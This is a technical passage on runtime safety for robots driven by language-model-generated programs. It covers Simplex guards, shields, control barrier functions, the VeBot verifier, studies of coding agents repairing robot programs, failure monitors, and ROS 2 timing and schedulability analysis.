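Phan and colleagues give a slightly more permissive condition. States during the period only have to be allowed, and those at the end have to be recoverable.

The check has two common forms. Engineers can calculate the recoverable states in advance, and the module looks up whether the predicted state is among them. The lookup is fast, but the calculation may be intractable for machines with many joints, and it often leaves out many recoverable states. Alternatively, the module can simulate the fallback manoeuvre from the predicted next state during every period. This needs more computing power on board, and the prediction gets less accurate the longer the manoeuvre lasts.

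### Why the rule keeps the robot safe

The proof is by induction over the checks. Let R be the set of recoverable states, let *x*ₖ be the robot's state at check *k*, and let F(*x*ₖ) contain every state the robot could pass through before the next check if the program stays in control. Under the rule, the program stays in control only if F(*x*ₖ) lies within R.

Suppose the robot is in a recoverable state at check *k*. If the program keeps control, every state up to and including the next check is recoverable, because the module has just tested this. If the module switches to the fallback, the robot stays in allowed states, and it stays recoverable because each point on a safe fallback path is the start of a safe fallback path. In both cases *x*ₖ₊₁ is in R and the robot has broken no rule on the way. A robot that starts in R therefore stays safe at every later check.

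The argument needs six premises:

1. The robot starts in a recoverable state.
2. The fallback controller really does keep the robot safe from every state in R.
3. F(*x*ₖ) includes every state that the real robot can reach in one period, whatever the program commands.
4. The module's estimate of the current state is correct, or its error stays within a bound that the calculation includes.
5. The module finishes each check on time, the switch takes effect within the assumed delay, and the program cannot bypass either.
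6. The allowed states exclude everything that people would count as harm.

The second or third premise fails if the model of the brakes or the floor is wrong, and some robots have no safe fallback manoeuvre. F contains more states when people may walk towards the robot, so the calculation has to assume a maximum speed for them.

None of the premises mentions the content of the program, which is the main difference from a proof made during review. Such a proof concerns one program, while the guard's proof covers all of them:

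> For every program P and every e: if G(e), then S(P under the guard, e).

Here G(*e*) means that the six premises hold in the course of events *e*, and S again means that the robot stays safe. The proof covers programs that no model has written yet. It still depends on facts about the world, but these are mostly about brakes, sensors and processors, which engineers can measure before deploying the robot.

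### How far from the table the dog must brake

Suppose the robot dog walks towards a table at 1 metre per second, its top speed. The guard checks every 0.1 seconds. The legs begin to slow down 0.2 seconds after the guard orders a halt, and the dog then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The range sensor can be wrong by 0.1 metres. These values are illustrative.

If the guard lets the program continue, the dog walks for another control period before the guard can act. That takes 0.1 metres. The reaction delay adds 0.2 metres and the braking 0.25. The table may also be 0.1 metres closer than the sensor reports. With control period *T*, reaction delay *r* and range error *ε*, the distance is:

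> v(T + r) + v²/2b + ε = 1 × 0.3 + 1/4 + 0.1 = 0.65 m

The guard must order braking as soon as the measured distance is 0.65 metres or less, whatever the program commands. The command from Project Fetch is one metre per second for five seconds. If the table starts four metres away and the readings are exact, the guard measures 0.7 metres after 3.3 seconds and does not brake. At the next check it measures 0.6 metres and orders braking. The dog stops 15 centimetres from the table, 4.1 seconds after it set off, with almost a second of the program's command left to run.

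Braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 2 metres per second the same dog would need 1.7 metres, but at 0.3 metres per second, the speed at which the fetching program approaches the ball, it would need only about 21 centimetres. That program walks the dog to within 30 centimetres of the ball. If the range sensor registers the ball as an obstacle, a guard with a fixed limit of 0.65 metres would stop the dog before it got that close, while a guard that recalculates the limit from each commanded speed would let it through.

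Railway engineers use nearly the same calculation. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, start from a train at position *x* that must not pass a point *e* on the track. It can accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B, and gets a new command at least every T seconds. The guard permits acceleration only if:

> x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e

The first three terms give the train's position after one more period at full acceleration, and the fourth gives its braking distance from the speed it has then. For the dog, A is zero because it already walks at top speed, and the delay and the range error add to the distance it needs. To show that the train never passes *e*, an engineer proves that *x* + *v*²/2B ≤ *e* holds at the start and remains true after every permitted command. This is the same induction as before, with the recoverable states written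 as a formula, and a proof assistant can check it.

### Checking the fallback as it goes

The fallback is easy to verify for a robot dog that can stand still, but much harder for a group of aircraft, which cannot stop and have to avoid one another. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the fallback in advance. Its decision module instead tests what the fallback proposes repeatedly during the run.

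In each period, the main controller proposes one command. The fallback controller extends it into a complete plan, such as "walk for another 0.1 seconds, then brake to a standstill". The decision module calculates where the plan would take the robot under every disturbance in its model. It accepts the plan only if the robot stays in allowed states throughout and would remain there if it repeated the last command forever. An accepted plan replaces the stored one. If the new plan fails the test, or the test takes too long, the module keeps the old plan. The robot then carries out the first command of the stored plan.

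The induction is now about the stored plan. If the first stored plan is safe, such as a plan to remain standing, and the module accepts only safe plans, then the stored plan is safe at every step. Both controllers can produce nonsense without endangering the robot. But it is hard to ensure that the module accepts only safe plans, because it needs a model of the robot that is accurate over the whole plan and enough time to compute with it.

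Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in simulation. They had twelve robots cross a circle at once, each to the opposite side. The module rejected ten proposals, and all twelve robots arrived. The closest pair came within 1.724 units of each other, and the rule required more than 1.7. In another test, neural networks for collision avoidance let two of three F-16s come within 175 feet of each other. With the architecture, the aircraft stayed at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required minimum of 1,500. Checking a plan for seven robots whose positions or movements were uncertain took about two milliseconds on a laptop, and the robots needed a new command only every 300 milliseconds.

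Such narrow margins are a good sign if the model is right, because the guard then hardly disturbs the main controller. A guard could keep a robot safe by never letting it move, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem, which states that the guard never intervenes if every command of the main controller is recoverable, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

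### Correcting one action at a time

A shield checks each proposed action individually against a set of rules. If the action breaks none of them, the shield allows it. Otherwise, the shield blocks it or substitutes another.

In *SafeTap*, Rodríguez and Sánchez build a shield for a simulated four-legged robot that takes commands in ordinary language. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, translates each command into 17 bits that specify which feet touch the ground now and next, the gait, one of 16 speed levels, a turn, and whether to crouch or jump. Another 20 bits describe the surroundings and the robot's state, including the terrain, the slope, the nearest obstacle, the wind and the battery. The rules restrict the robot's actions according to these conditions. On slippery ground the speed level must not exceed 3, on steep slopes the robot must not gallop, and with a low battery it must not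 jump.

Before the robot moves, a synthesis program models the situation as a game between the shield and the robot's surroundings. The surroundings may change in any way that the encoding and a few stated limits permit, and the shield must respond to every change with an action that obeys all the rules. If the shield can always do this, the program outputs a table of the actions to take. Otherwise, the rules are impossible to guarantee and someone has to change them. The game is finite because the bits allow only about a million descriptions of the surroundings.

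During the run, the shield only has to consult the table. If someone tells the robot to gallop forward quickly on a slippery floor, it trots at moderate speed instead. The table also has a memory, so it can enforce rules about sequences, such as making the robot stop when it keeps slipping for several steps.

Like a review, this table is prepared before the run. But it contains an answer for each possible sensor reading, and the reading during the run determines which answer is used.

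### Slowing down near a boundary

Simplex leaves the program alone until the last safe moment and then brakes hard. A control barrier function intervenes more gradually. It is a function *h* of the robot's state that is zero on the boundary of a safe set and positive inside, and the guard allows only commands for which:

> dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes under the command. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The inequality allows *h* to fall quickly far from the boundary, where *h* is large, but only slowly close to it. On the boundary, *h* cannot fall at all, so the robot never crosses it. Among the commands that satisfy the inequality, the guard sends the one closest to what the program requested.

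For the dog, the distance *d* to the table would be a poor choice of *h*. Its rate of change is just the current speed, which a new acceleration cannot alter at that instant, so the inequality would not restrict the acceleration at all. A better choice comes from the condition for a recoverable state. With a braking rate of 2, let *h* = 4*d* − *v*², which is positive when the dog can stop in less than the remaining distance. If α(*h*) is simply *h*, the inequality becomes a limit on the acceleration *a*:

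> a ≤ (4d − v²)/2v − 2

This example has a dog walking at 1 metre per second and ignores delay and range error. At 1.25 metres from the table the limit is zero, so the dog may keep its speed but not increase it. At 0.75 metres it must brake at half strength, and at 0.25 metres at full strength. A steeper α lets the dog approach faster and makes it brake later and harder.

The method works only if every safe state has at least one possible command that satisfies the inequality. Here full braking always does. Hobbs and colleagues note that finding a suitable *h* is the difficult part for more complicated machines. The inequality also describes continuous motion, while in practice a guard checks it only once per period.

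Related functions called barrier certificates can prove that a fallback controller is safe and determine when a Simplex architecture should switch to it. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* derives the switching rule automatically for small electricity grids controlled by neural networks. When the network would have caused a safety violation, the system switched to the fallback only a few control periods beforehand, on average.

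| Guard | What engineers must model | What they prove | How it intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The robot's motion for one period under any command, then under the fallback | The fallback keeps the robot safe from every recoverable state | Replaces the main controller until a condition for return holds |
| Black-Box Simplex | The robot's motion over a whole plan | The module accepts only plans that stay safe forever | Carries on with the last accepted plan |
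| Shield | Actions, situations and the rules that connect them | The shield can always answer with an action that keeps the rules | Blocks or replaces one action |
| Control barrier function | How each command changes the state | Some command always satisfies the inequality, and any such command keeps the robot in the safe set | Changes the command as little as possible |

### Tests on language-driven robots

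Rodríguez and Sánchez tested four simulated robots, from a light indoor robot to one for rough terrain, with and without their shield. Each robot went through 120 random scenarios of 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds. When a person gave the commands, the unshielded robots broke the rules 495 times, about once per scenario. With a language model as planner, they broke the rules 560 times, or 356 times when the planner also received explanations of why actions were unsafe. The shielded robots broke no rules in any of the three conditions. A check took about 0.1 milliseconds, and the robot needs a new command every 20 milliseconds.

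The robots also walked more slowly. In another test with odd instructions, such as dancing like a kangaroo, the shield reduced violations from 123 to zero and reduced average speed by about 35%.

The zeros were expected, because the synthesis guarantees them if the software is correct and the 20 bits describe the surroundings correctly, as they did in the simulation. The experiment therefore confirms that the shield enforces its rules quickly enough, but not that the rules keep a robot from falling. *SafeTap* reports 104 instability events without the shield but does not report how many occurred with it. Sensor noise and real ground contact are left to the planned tests on a physical robot.

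*Plug in the Safety Chip*, by Yang, Raman and colleagues, describes an earlier guard that has run on real hardware. An expert states safety rules in English, GPT-4 translates them into temporal logic, and the expert checks the translation. Software turns the formulas into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that tracks which rules the robot has triggered so far. Before each action, the automaton tests whether the action would break a rule. If it would, the guard blocks the action and sends the model the reason, and the model proposes another action.

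In a simulated household, the robot had 20 tasks, each with up to five rules, such as closing the fridge after opening it. An agent that did not know the rules followed them in 30% of runs. With the rules in its prompt, it followed them in 56% to 62% of runs. With the guard, the figure was 100%, and the robot still completed 98% of the tasks. It fell to 94% when nobody checked the translated formulas, because some rules no longer meant what the expert had intended.

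Yang and colleagues then put the guard on a Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, and raised the number of rules to ten. The guarded agent kept the rules in every run. An agent with the rules in its prompt kept them in 34% of runs, and in none once there were more than five rules. Code as Policies, which writes a whole program at once, kept them in 55%. The sample was small, with two tasks each run twice for each number of rules. The model dates from 2023, and current models would probably follow ten written rules far better. The guard's result depends less on the model than on the expert's formulas and on the correct object information that the researchers supplied.

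The guard was never attached to Code as Policies, because a finished program has no natural place for a message prompting the model to revise its plan. Engineers could build the check into the primitives, so that every call passes through it. That would protect the surroundings, but the task might fail. If the guard blocked the first walking command in the ball-fetching program, the robot would still wait five seconds and then look for the ball from the wrong place.

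### A learned controller on real machines

The shield in *SafeTap* checks a command every 20 milliseconds but has run only in simulation. The guard on the Spot ran on a real robot but checks whole actions, such as picking up the mail. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) tests guards that act within fractions of a second on two real machines, which are controlled by small neural networks instead of generated programs. The network runs on one virtual computer, and the decision module and the fallback run on another on the same chip. Only the second has access to the motors. A crash or an intruder on the first therefore cannot disable the guard.

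One machine is a wheeled rover in a corridor. A laser scanner measures the distance to obstacles every 100 milliseconds. As obstacles get closer, the guard limits the rover's speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stops it. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the guard triggered a stop within one period. In another run, the researchers doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack. The guard slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover reached its goal without a collision.

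These limits came from trials, because the wheels slid on the smooth floor in ways that were hard to calculate. Nesti and colleagues drove the rover towards a wall at its top speed of about 3 metres per second, and it stopped in time. This is good evidence for that floor, but it doesn't prove that the fallback can stop the rover from every state in which the guard might activate it.

The other machine is a rod that balances upright on a rotating arm and needs a new command every 4 milliseconds. For this machine, the researchers did calculate a region from which the fallback can recover. The guard switches to the fallback when the rod leaves this region and returns control to the network only when the rod is close to upright again. It also switches if the network's command arrives too late. In the tests, someone pushed the rod so hard that the network began to lose control of it, and the fallback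 kept it from falling.

But this guard tests only where the rod is, without predicting where it could be at the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires this prediction, because one bad command could put the rod beyond recovery before the next check. They left it out because time and memory were limited and the calculated region was much smaller than the true one. The rod never fell for this reason in their experiments, but the induction does not cover this case.

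## The case for checking the program step by step as it runs

A runtime guard can stop the robot dog in front of a table, but it cannot rewrite the program so that the dog still reaches the ball. Supporters of stepwise checking want to catch the problem one step earlier and change the program. They verify as much of it as the known facts allow, then have the robot run that part and sense its surroundings again. Then they verify the rest or have the model rewrite it.

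A proof made in advance needs assumptions about the whole run. Suppose instead that the program consists of parts P₁ to Pₙ, and let *o*ₖ be everything the robot has sensed before part *k*. A stepwise checker only has to establish:

> For every e that agrees with oₖ: if Aₖ(e), then S(Pₖ, e).

The observations rule out many courses of events that a reviewer would have to consider, such as those in which the door ahead is shut. The assumptions Aₖ also have to hold only while part *k* runs, which may take a few seconds.

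But a safe part *k* doesn't guarantee that a safe part *k* + 1 exists. A robot might pick up a full pan after a valid check and then find every worktop occupied. Each part should therefore end in a state where the robot can safely wait. This is usually possible for a wheeled robot with an empty gripper, but not for a drone with a low battery.

A stepwise checker also has the program's next instructions, which most guards don't use. It can therefore catch problems unrelated to collisions, such as an upcoming attempt to grasp a cup that is out of reach.

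### A verifier that waits for facts

*An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes VeBot, a checker of this kind built for a wheeled household robot with an arm. The model writes its programs in a small language instead of Python. Each instruction calls one primitive, such as driving to a point or grasping a named object, and the language has conditions and loops like Python's. The program below is invented but follows the language's rules.

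```
slam;
goto 1,4,90;
seen = get_objects;
if "cup" in seen :
    grasp "cup";
    goto 3,2,0;
```

The first instruction starts the software that maps the rooms and locates the robot on the map. The numbers after `goto` are two coordinates and the direction the robot should face.

The program first goes through ordinary pre-execution review, in which a compiler checks its text for malformed numbers and words, instructions with missing parts, such as `goto 1,4`, which lacks a direction, and errors of meaning, such as a `goto` before the mapping software has started. The compiler sends the model all the errors it can find together, with the line, faulty fragment and cause of each, and the model then corrects the program.

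When the text is correct, the compiler turns the program into a control-flow graph, which shows the possible orders of instructions. In the example, the graph forks at the `if`. A second component, the runtime verifier, follows the graph from the start and tests each instruction's preconditions against the latest data, which include the robot's position, its gripper, the detected objects and the map. A movement must not cause a collision, and a grasp needs a target the arm can reach. The instruction `forward 3` fails if the robot has only two metres of free space. VeBot would therefore reject the command from Project Fetch before the robot moved, if the table was on the map.

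Suppose the point (1,4) lies in an area the robot hasn't seen yet. The verifier can't determine whether the robot can get there, so it suspends the check and inserts a drive to the nearest point that is reachable on the known map. The robot maps more of the room as it drives, and the verifier then resumes at the same `goto`. It suspends again at the `if`, because `seen` has no value until the camera has taken an image. If the cup is there and within reach, the verifier accepts the grasp. If a chair blocks (3,2), the verifier reports the unreachable point to the model, which rewrites the remaining instructions.

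When the verifier accepts an instruction, it updates its data with the instruction's expected effect and goes on to the next one. Several instructions can pass before the robot carries out any of them, so checking each group is still a short pre-execution review, though with more recent data. If the cup slips out of the gripper while the robot is carrying out such a group, the robot may drive off without it. Nie and colleagues leave re-verifying a program after an unexpected change to future work.

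### What VeBot achieved

Nie and colleagues tested VeBot with five language models on 35 simulated tasks, which included fetching objects, exploring rooms and answering vague requests such as "I am thirsty". VeBot succeeded in more than 88% of the tasks with every model, while none of the three alternatives reached 60%. The alternatives all had the model write Python. Code as Policies ran the first program without checks, a variant of it returned Python's error messages to the model, and ProgPrompt had the model write checks into its own program. In 15 tasks with a real robot in a single room, VeBot succeeded in 80% to 93%, depending on the model, and the alternatives in 20% to 53%.

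A task counted as a success if the code ran without program errors or runtime failures after at most five rounds of repair. A robot that responds to "I am thirsty" by fetching an empty cup would succeed by this definition. The definition is also close to what VeBot checks, so the results measure how well programs avoid crashes and collisions more than how well they do what the person wanted.

With VeBot, the models write in a simpler language, receive clearer error messages and have their instructions checked against the map. Nie and colleagues did not test these features separately, so much of the gain may come from the compiler, which runs before the robot moves. The models were also weak by current standards. The best known was OpenAI's GPT-4o, and newer models would make fewer of the errors that a compiler catches. The checks against the map should stay useful for longer, because even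 a better model lacks information about where someone has left a chair.

### Can a model find its own mistake?

VeBot's repairs are fairly easy because the error message identifies the faulty instruction and gives the reason. There is no such message when a robot drops a wrench. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined how well coding agents repair programs after physical failures, using nine simulated tasks and about 28,000 runs.

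They compared the models on five of the tasks: hanging a wrench on a hook, dropping syringes through a hole in a disposal box, fitting a gear onto a peg, plugging in a USB-C connector, and threading a cable past two pegs into a port. Each agent wrote a program, which ran on four layouts of the scene. The agent then received a report on what happened at each step and revised the program. After two such rounds, the average success rates on ten unseen layouts were as follows.

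| Model | First program | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (three settings) | 41–57% | 62–67% | 74–81% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 74% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 57% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33% | 41% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 47% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45% | 46% | 46% |
| Kimi K3 | 39% | 43% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 38% | 43% | 44% |

Programs written by people reached 82% on the same five tasks, and the best Opus 5 setting came within a percentage point of that. It did better than the human-written programs on the cable task (76% against 47%) but much worse on the syringe task (45% against 90%).

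Most models started with similar scores and then diverged. Sonnet 5 and one setting of Opus 5 both began at 45%, but after two rounds Sonnet 5 was at 46% and Opus 5 was at 74%. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest agent in *Embodied First Exam*, gained only five points. Chen and colleagues conclude that writing a plausible program and repairing it are distinct abilities. More thinking did not reliably help. DeepSeek V4 spent a median of 29 minutes on each session and gained six points, while GPT-6 Sol spent three minutes and gained twenty, all on the USB-C task.

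Repairing a program in the middle of a job would be harder than it was in the study, where the agents made their repairs between runs and the simulator reset the scene each time. The agents' reports gave the exact positions of objects, which a real robot has to estimate, and the agents could copy parts of the human-written programs. The median session took 3 to 12 minutes for most models. During a real task, the robot would have to wait that long, still holding whatever it had picked up.

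### Failures that appear after their cause

Chen and colleagues tested what helps an agent locate a fault by giving Opus 5 reports on the same failed runs in varying detail. In the wrench task, agents that were told only how each run started and ended kept revising the final reach towards the hook, because that was where the robot visibly missed. The cause was several steps earlier, where the program had misjudged the position of the ring at the end of the wrench. These agents succeeded 7% of the time. Success rose to 45% for agents given a report on every arm movement, and to 90% for those given a report on every step of the program, including the camera steps in which nothing moves.

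More detailed reports did not always help. On the syringe task, start-and-end reports led to 90% success, compared with 50% for reports on every step. When the syringe ends up lying across the hole, its final position already shows what went wrong. Across all the formats, report length was only weakly related to how much the agents improved.

Delayed failures are difficult for stepwise checking to handle. A verifier may accept the camera step, the grasp and the carry because each one's preconditions hold, and find a problem only at the hook. The robot may then have to put the wrench down and grip it somewhere else. A model that rewrites only the instructions after the detected error, as in VeBot, may never correct the cause. Testing the result of each step as well as the preconditions of the next could reduce this problem, for instance by measuring the ring's position again from a second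 viewpoint before the arm moves.

An agent may correctly diagnose a problem and still not fix it. In one run of a cooking task, Claude Fable 5.1 used exact object positions to develop a program that lifted a pot by a narrow tab on its handle and succeeded at least 90% of the time. When the program had to rely on cameras instead, success fell to 30% or less, and eventually to zero. The agent repeatedly identified the tab as the problem, but it kept adjusting the reach and the retries instead of choosing a different grip. In pilot runs, agents that were told their last change had made things worse still built on that change, so the researchers added a rule that restores the earlier program. But restoring the program doesn't undo what a robot has already done to the scene while running a bad revision.

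### What still goes wrong

Chen and colleagues put the programs through two quick checks before scoring them. A static check rejected 9% of the agents' first proposals for a revision, always because the program computed a tool's name while running, so the check could not identify the tool. All of these passed after one correction. A short trial run then crashed in 3% of cases, mostly because of wrong data types, wrong arguments or programs that did not load. The agents repaired 88% of these crashes.

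Ordinary programming errors were therefore rare, and most were easy to fix. Chen and colleagues sorted the failures that remained in the final programs into ten categories.

| Category | What happened | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Placement | The object ended up in the wrong place or position | 49% |
| Planning | The planner found no feasible grasp or path | 13% |
| Step limit | The program ran out of time | 10% |
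| Perception | The program could not find an object or part | 8% |
| Self-check | The program ended itself as failed | 7% |
| Grasp | The gripper missed or lost the object | 6% |
| Reach | The hand stopped short of its target or strayed from it | 5% |
| Program bug | The code crashed or misused a tool | 1% |
| Infrastructure | The simulation or the computer failed | 1% |
| Release | The object was in place, but another condition, such as letting go, was not met | under 1% |

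In 93% of the placement failures, the program finished without reporting an error even though the object was in the wrong place. These made up nearly half of all failures, and a checker that relies on error messages would miss them. The categories are based on where a failure became visible, so a bad grasp that ruins the placement may count as a placement failure.

### Repairing the program before it goes to work

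If diagnosis takes minutes and several attempts, developers may prefer to do it before the robot starts its real work. In *ACE-CaP-0*, Claude Opus 5.5 developed the programs for real arms this way. It ran each program on the robot, studied the result and revised the code, with a person resetting the scene at most ten times. It could also ask a person to guide the arms through the task, or build a simulation to answer a particular question. The team then froze the program so that no model could change it during the trials.

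The team compared several ways of developing a program to plug in a charger. One agent saw demonstrations and then refined its program entirely in simulation. That program failed all 30 trials on the real robot because it could not grasp the plug, probably because the simulated depth camera lacked the real camera's blind zone at close range. An agent that worked on the robot without simulation reached a success rate of 87%, and one that could use both reached 100%. Each result comes from a single development run, so a repeat might change the order of the better methods, but the complete failure shows how heavily a program can depend on simulated sensor data.

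A frozen program took between one and just over two minutes to run on average, depending on the task, but the charger program took 2.6 hours to develop. That development time is reasonable for a job that a robot will repeat hundreds of times, but far too long for a household robot that gets a new request every few minutes. When a trial goes wrong, a frozen program can also recover only if someone anticipated the problem and wrote a recovery into the code.

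### Monitors that models write or run

Catching failures that raise no error requires comparing what happened with what should have happened. A language model can do this by judging camera images itself during the run, or by writing a monitor, a small program that does the checking.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes Sentinel, a system that combines a model's judgement with a faster test. The fast test measures whether a robot's successive actions are consistent with one another, which exposes erratic behaviour almost at once. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, detects less urgent failures, in which the robot acts consistently but makes no progress. Together the two checks detected 18% more failures than either did alone. The robots ran learned controllers, which can switch erratically between ways of doing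 a task. A generated program with fixed rules seldom does this, so the progress check is more likely to be useful for it than the consistency test.

A model can also check each step separately. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to compare images from before and after a step and decide whether the step succeeded. The training set had more than 36,000 examples, about half of them failures. On three sets of real-world images, the model judged 77% to 86% of executed steps correctly. They then added it to a robot arm that follows plans written by a language model. If the checker reported a failure, the system planned again or repeated the step, up to three times.

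Under normal conditions, the arm completed 34 of 60 tasks without the checker and 44 with it. When people moved or swapped objects during the task, it completed 9 without the checker and 38 with it. This is direct evidence that checks between steps can help a robot cope with unexpected changes, which VeBot does not yet attempt. An untrained version of the same model also helped when people interfered, raising the number of completed tasks from 9 to 25, but under normal conditions it lowered the number from 34 to 28.

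False alarms probably explain much of this difference. Suppose that a checker is right 85% of the time, both for steps that worked and for steps that failed. If half of the steps fail, 85% of its alarms are correct. If only one step in twenty fails, the share of correct alarms is:

> (0.05 × 0.85) / (0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.15) ≈ 0.23

About three alarms in four would then make the robot repeat something that had worked. A checker that is good enough for an unreliable robot can therefore harm a reliable one. Guardian takes 4.3 seconds per check when it reasons first. A slightly less accurate version that skips the reasoning takes 0.7 seconds. That is fast enough for checks between steps, but too slow to catch a cup as it tips.

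A monitor written as code can run much faster. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, describes a system called Code-as-Monitor. A model writes code that tests conditions on where things are and when, and the system represents the relevant objects as simple geometric shapes so that the tests keep up with the control loop. For a robot carrying tea, the code might test many times a second whether the cup is within ten degrees of vertical.

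### A monitor for the wrong condition

Code-as-Monitor tests whether the generated code runs before using it. Wan and colleagues point out that it does not test whether the code checks the condition the task requires. If the model wrongly sets a cup's tilt limit at forty degrees, the monitor will run without error while the tea spills. If the same model wrote the robot's program, the program may contain the same mistake, as with a generated specification.

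In an early run of the USB-C task in the study by Chen and colleagues, the plug was deep enough in the socket and almost perfectly aligned, and the feedback report listed it as seated. The run still scored zero because the task required the gripper to release the plug, and it had not. A monitor that tested only whether the plug was seated would have counted this run as a success. Once the researchers told the agent the full condition for success, its next program succeeded in all four training runs.

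In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, a paper on combining language models with runtime monitoring, Ferrando (2025) warns that subtle flaws in generated conditions can undermine the safety that monitoring should provide. He would let models propose conditions and predict what may happen next, but use formal methods to build and enforce the monitors. If a prediction is unreliable, the system would discard it and fall back on ordinary monitoring. This limits the damage from bad predictions, but a formally correct monitor can still enforce a mistranslated condition, so a person has to check the condition itself.

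The results from VeBot suggest that people should write at least the general conditions. ProgPrompt, where the model writes its own checks, succeeded in at most 53% of the real tasks, and Nie and colleagues report that these checks were often missing for critical instructions. VeBot's preconditions belong to the primitives, so engineers can write them once and every later program gets them, even if the model leaves out its own checks. But a precondition for grasping can't verify that the robot has picked the cup the person wanted.

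A model will probably still have to write the conditions that depend on the task, since nobody wants to write a new monitor by hand for every request. Developers can test such a monitor on recordings of runs whose outcome they know, just as they can test a program's specification on right and wrong answers. A recording of the gripper still holding the plug would have revealed the flaw in a monitor that checked only whether the plug was seated. If a task has no recordings yet, a person can at least read the condition, which is usually much shorter than the program.

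## Can timing failures be found before execution?

A check between two instructions comes too late if the robot gets into trouble during one of them. Suppose the robot dog has to look for the ball while it walks:

```python
set_velocity(1.0, 0.0, 0.0)     # forward, 1 m/s, until the next command
ball = detect_object("ball")    # usually takes 0.4 s
stop()
```

Unlike the commands in the earlier program, this velocity command has no duration. The detector usually takes 0.4 seconds, so the developer expects the dog to walk 40 centimetres before it receives the stop command. If the computer is busy and the detector takes 3 seconds, the dog walks 3 metres, unless its base stops by itself when no new command arrives. Every instruction is correct and the detector finds the ball, but the stop command comes too late.

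### How a correct command comes late

The detector call in this example is a blocking call, meaning that the program does nothing else until the function returns. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (Casini, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a call can also delay other functions on a robot that uses ROS 2. ROS 2 programs consist largely of callbacks, which are functions that run when a message arrives or a timer expires. A component called the executor decides which callback runs next. The default executor runs one callback at a time and never interrupts it for another, so a detector that runs for 3 seconds in one callback delays all the others.

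The executor also works in rounds. It collects the callbacks that are ready, runs each once, and only then looks for new ones. A callback that becomes ready just after a round starts waits until the round ends, however urgent it is. A timer that should read a range sensor every 50 milliseconds misses about sixty readings during the 3 seconds. Afterwards, ROS 2 runs the timer's callback once instead of making up all the missed readings.

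Messages wait in a queue, and the program gets the oldest first. If the camera sends ten images a second, the detector takes 3 seconds and the queue is long enough, thirty images are waiting when the detector finishes. The next image the program processes is undamaged but 3 seconds old. If the robot is driving forward at 1 metre per second, an obstacle that is 4 metres away in that image is now 1 metre away.

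A stop command can be delayed in the same way if another program sends it as an ordinary message. In the ROS 2 releases from 2020 to 2024, the executor runs timer callbacks first, then message callbacks in the order the developer registered them. A stop callback registered last therefore waits for the current callback, the rest of the round, and nearly every callback in the next round.

### What the program's text reveals

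A reviewer can spot the danger in the three-line program, which starts a movement with no end and then calls a function that may take any amount of time. A static checker could search for this pattern, given a list of the primitives that block and the interface document's rules for when commands expire. The rule "never sleep while moving" would be too broad. It would flag the ball-fetching program, which sleeps while the dog walks but is fine because the commands in its loop soon expire.

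Published checkers seldom look for timing problems. None of the eight categories of checks in *From Language Models to Control Policies* concerns timing. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) uses a second language model to review robot code, with a prompt that lists five kinds of problem: random trial and error, methods that ignore geometry, redundant operations, missing error handling, and needless complexity. A slow detector could count as missing error handling, but only if the reviewing model identifies it as such. A sixth item about blocking calls would be easy to add.

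The usual fix is a timeout, which ends the call to the detector after, say, half a second. This works only if the computer can interrupt the call. A reviewer can check that too, but cannot tell from the code whether the detector will take 0.4 seconds or 3.

### Calculating the longest delay

Engineers who build brakes and autopilots calculate delays in advance. They start with each task's worst-case execution time, the most processor time it can need on a particular processor for any permitted input. They find this time by measuring the task, analysing its possible paths, or estimating cautiously. They then use schedulability analysis to check whether all the tasks still meet their deadlines when they share the processor.

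Hasan, Mostafiz and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAGRT*, give the standard formula for a single processor that always runs the most frequent task first and can interrupt the others. Let C be a task's worst-case execution time and T the interval at which it repeats. The longest time R between the moment task *i* is ready and the moment it finishes satisfies:

> Rᵢ = Cᵢ + Σⱼ ⌈Rᵢ / Tⱼ⌉ Cⱼ

The sum covers every task *j* with a higher priority. The brackets round up, so ⌈Rᵢ/Tⱼ⌉ is the most times task *j* can start while task *i* is waiting or running. Rᵢ appears on both sides, so engineers start with Rᵢ = Cᵢ and recalculate until the value stops changing.

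Suppose the dog's detector needs 300 milliseconds of processor time, and a more frequent control task needs 5 milliseconds out of every 20. The calculation gives 300, then 375, 395 and finally 400 milliseconds, which is the 0.4 seconds that the developer expected. Now someone starts a mapping program that needs 130 milliseconds out of every 200 and has priority over the detector. The same formula gives:

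> 300 + 150 × 5 + 15 × 130 = 3,000 ms

The detector does no more work than before, but its worst-case delay has risen from 0.4 to 3 seconds. A reviewer who knew about the mapping program could have predicted the increase exactly.

There is also a quicker test. The utilization U is the share of processor time that all the tasks together may need, which is the sum of C/T. If N independent tasks run under the same scheduling rule, and each must finish before it is due to start again, they all meet their deadlines whenever:

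> U ≤ N(2^(1/N) − 1)

The limit falls towards 0.69 as the number of tasks grows. A set of tasks above the limit may still meet its deadlines, but engineers need the longer calculation to show it.

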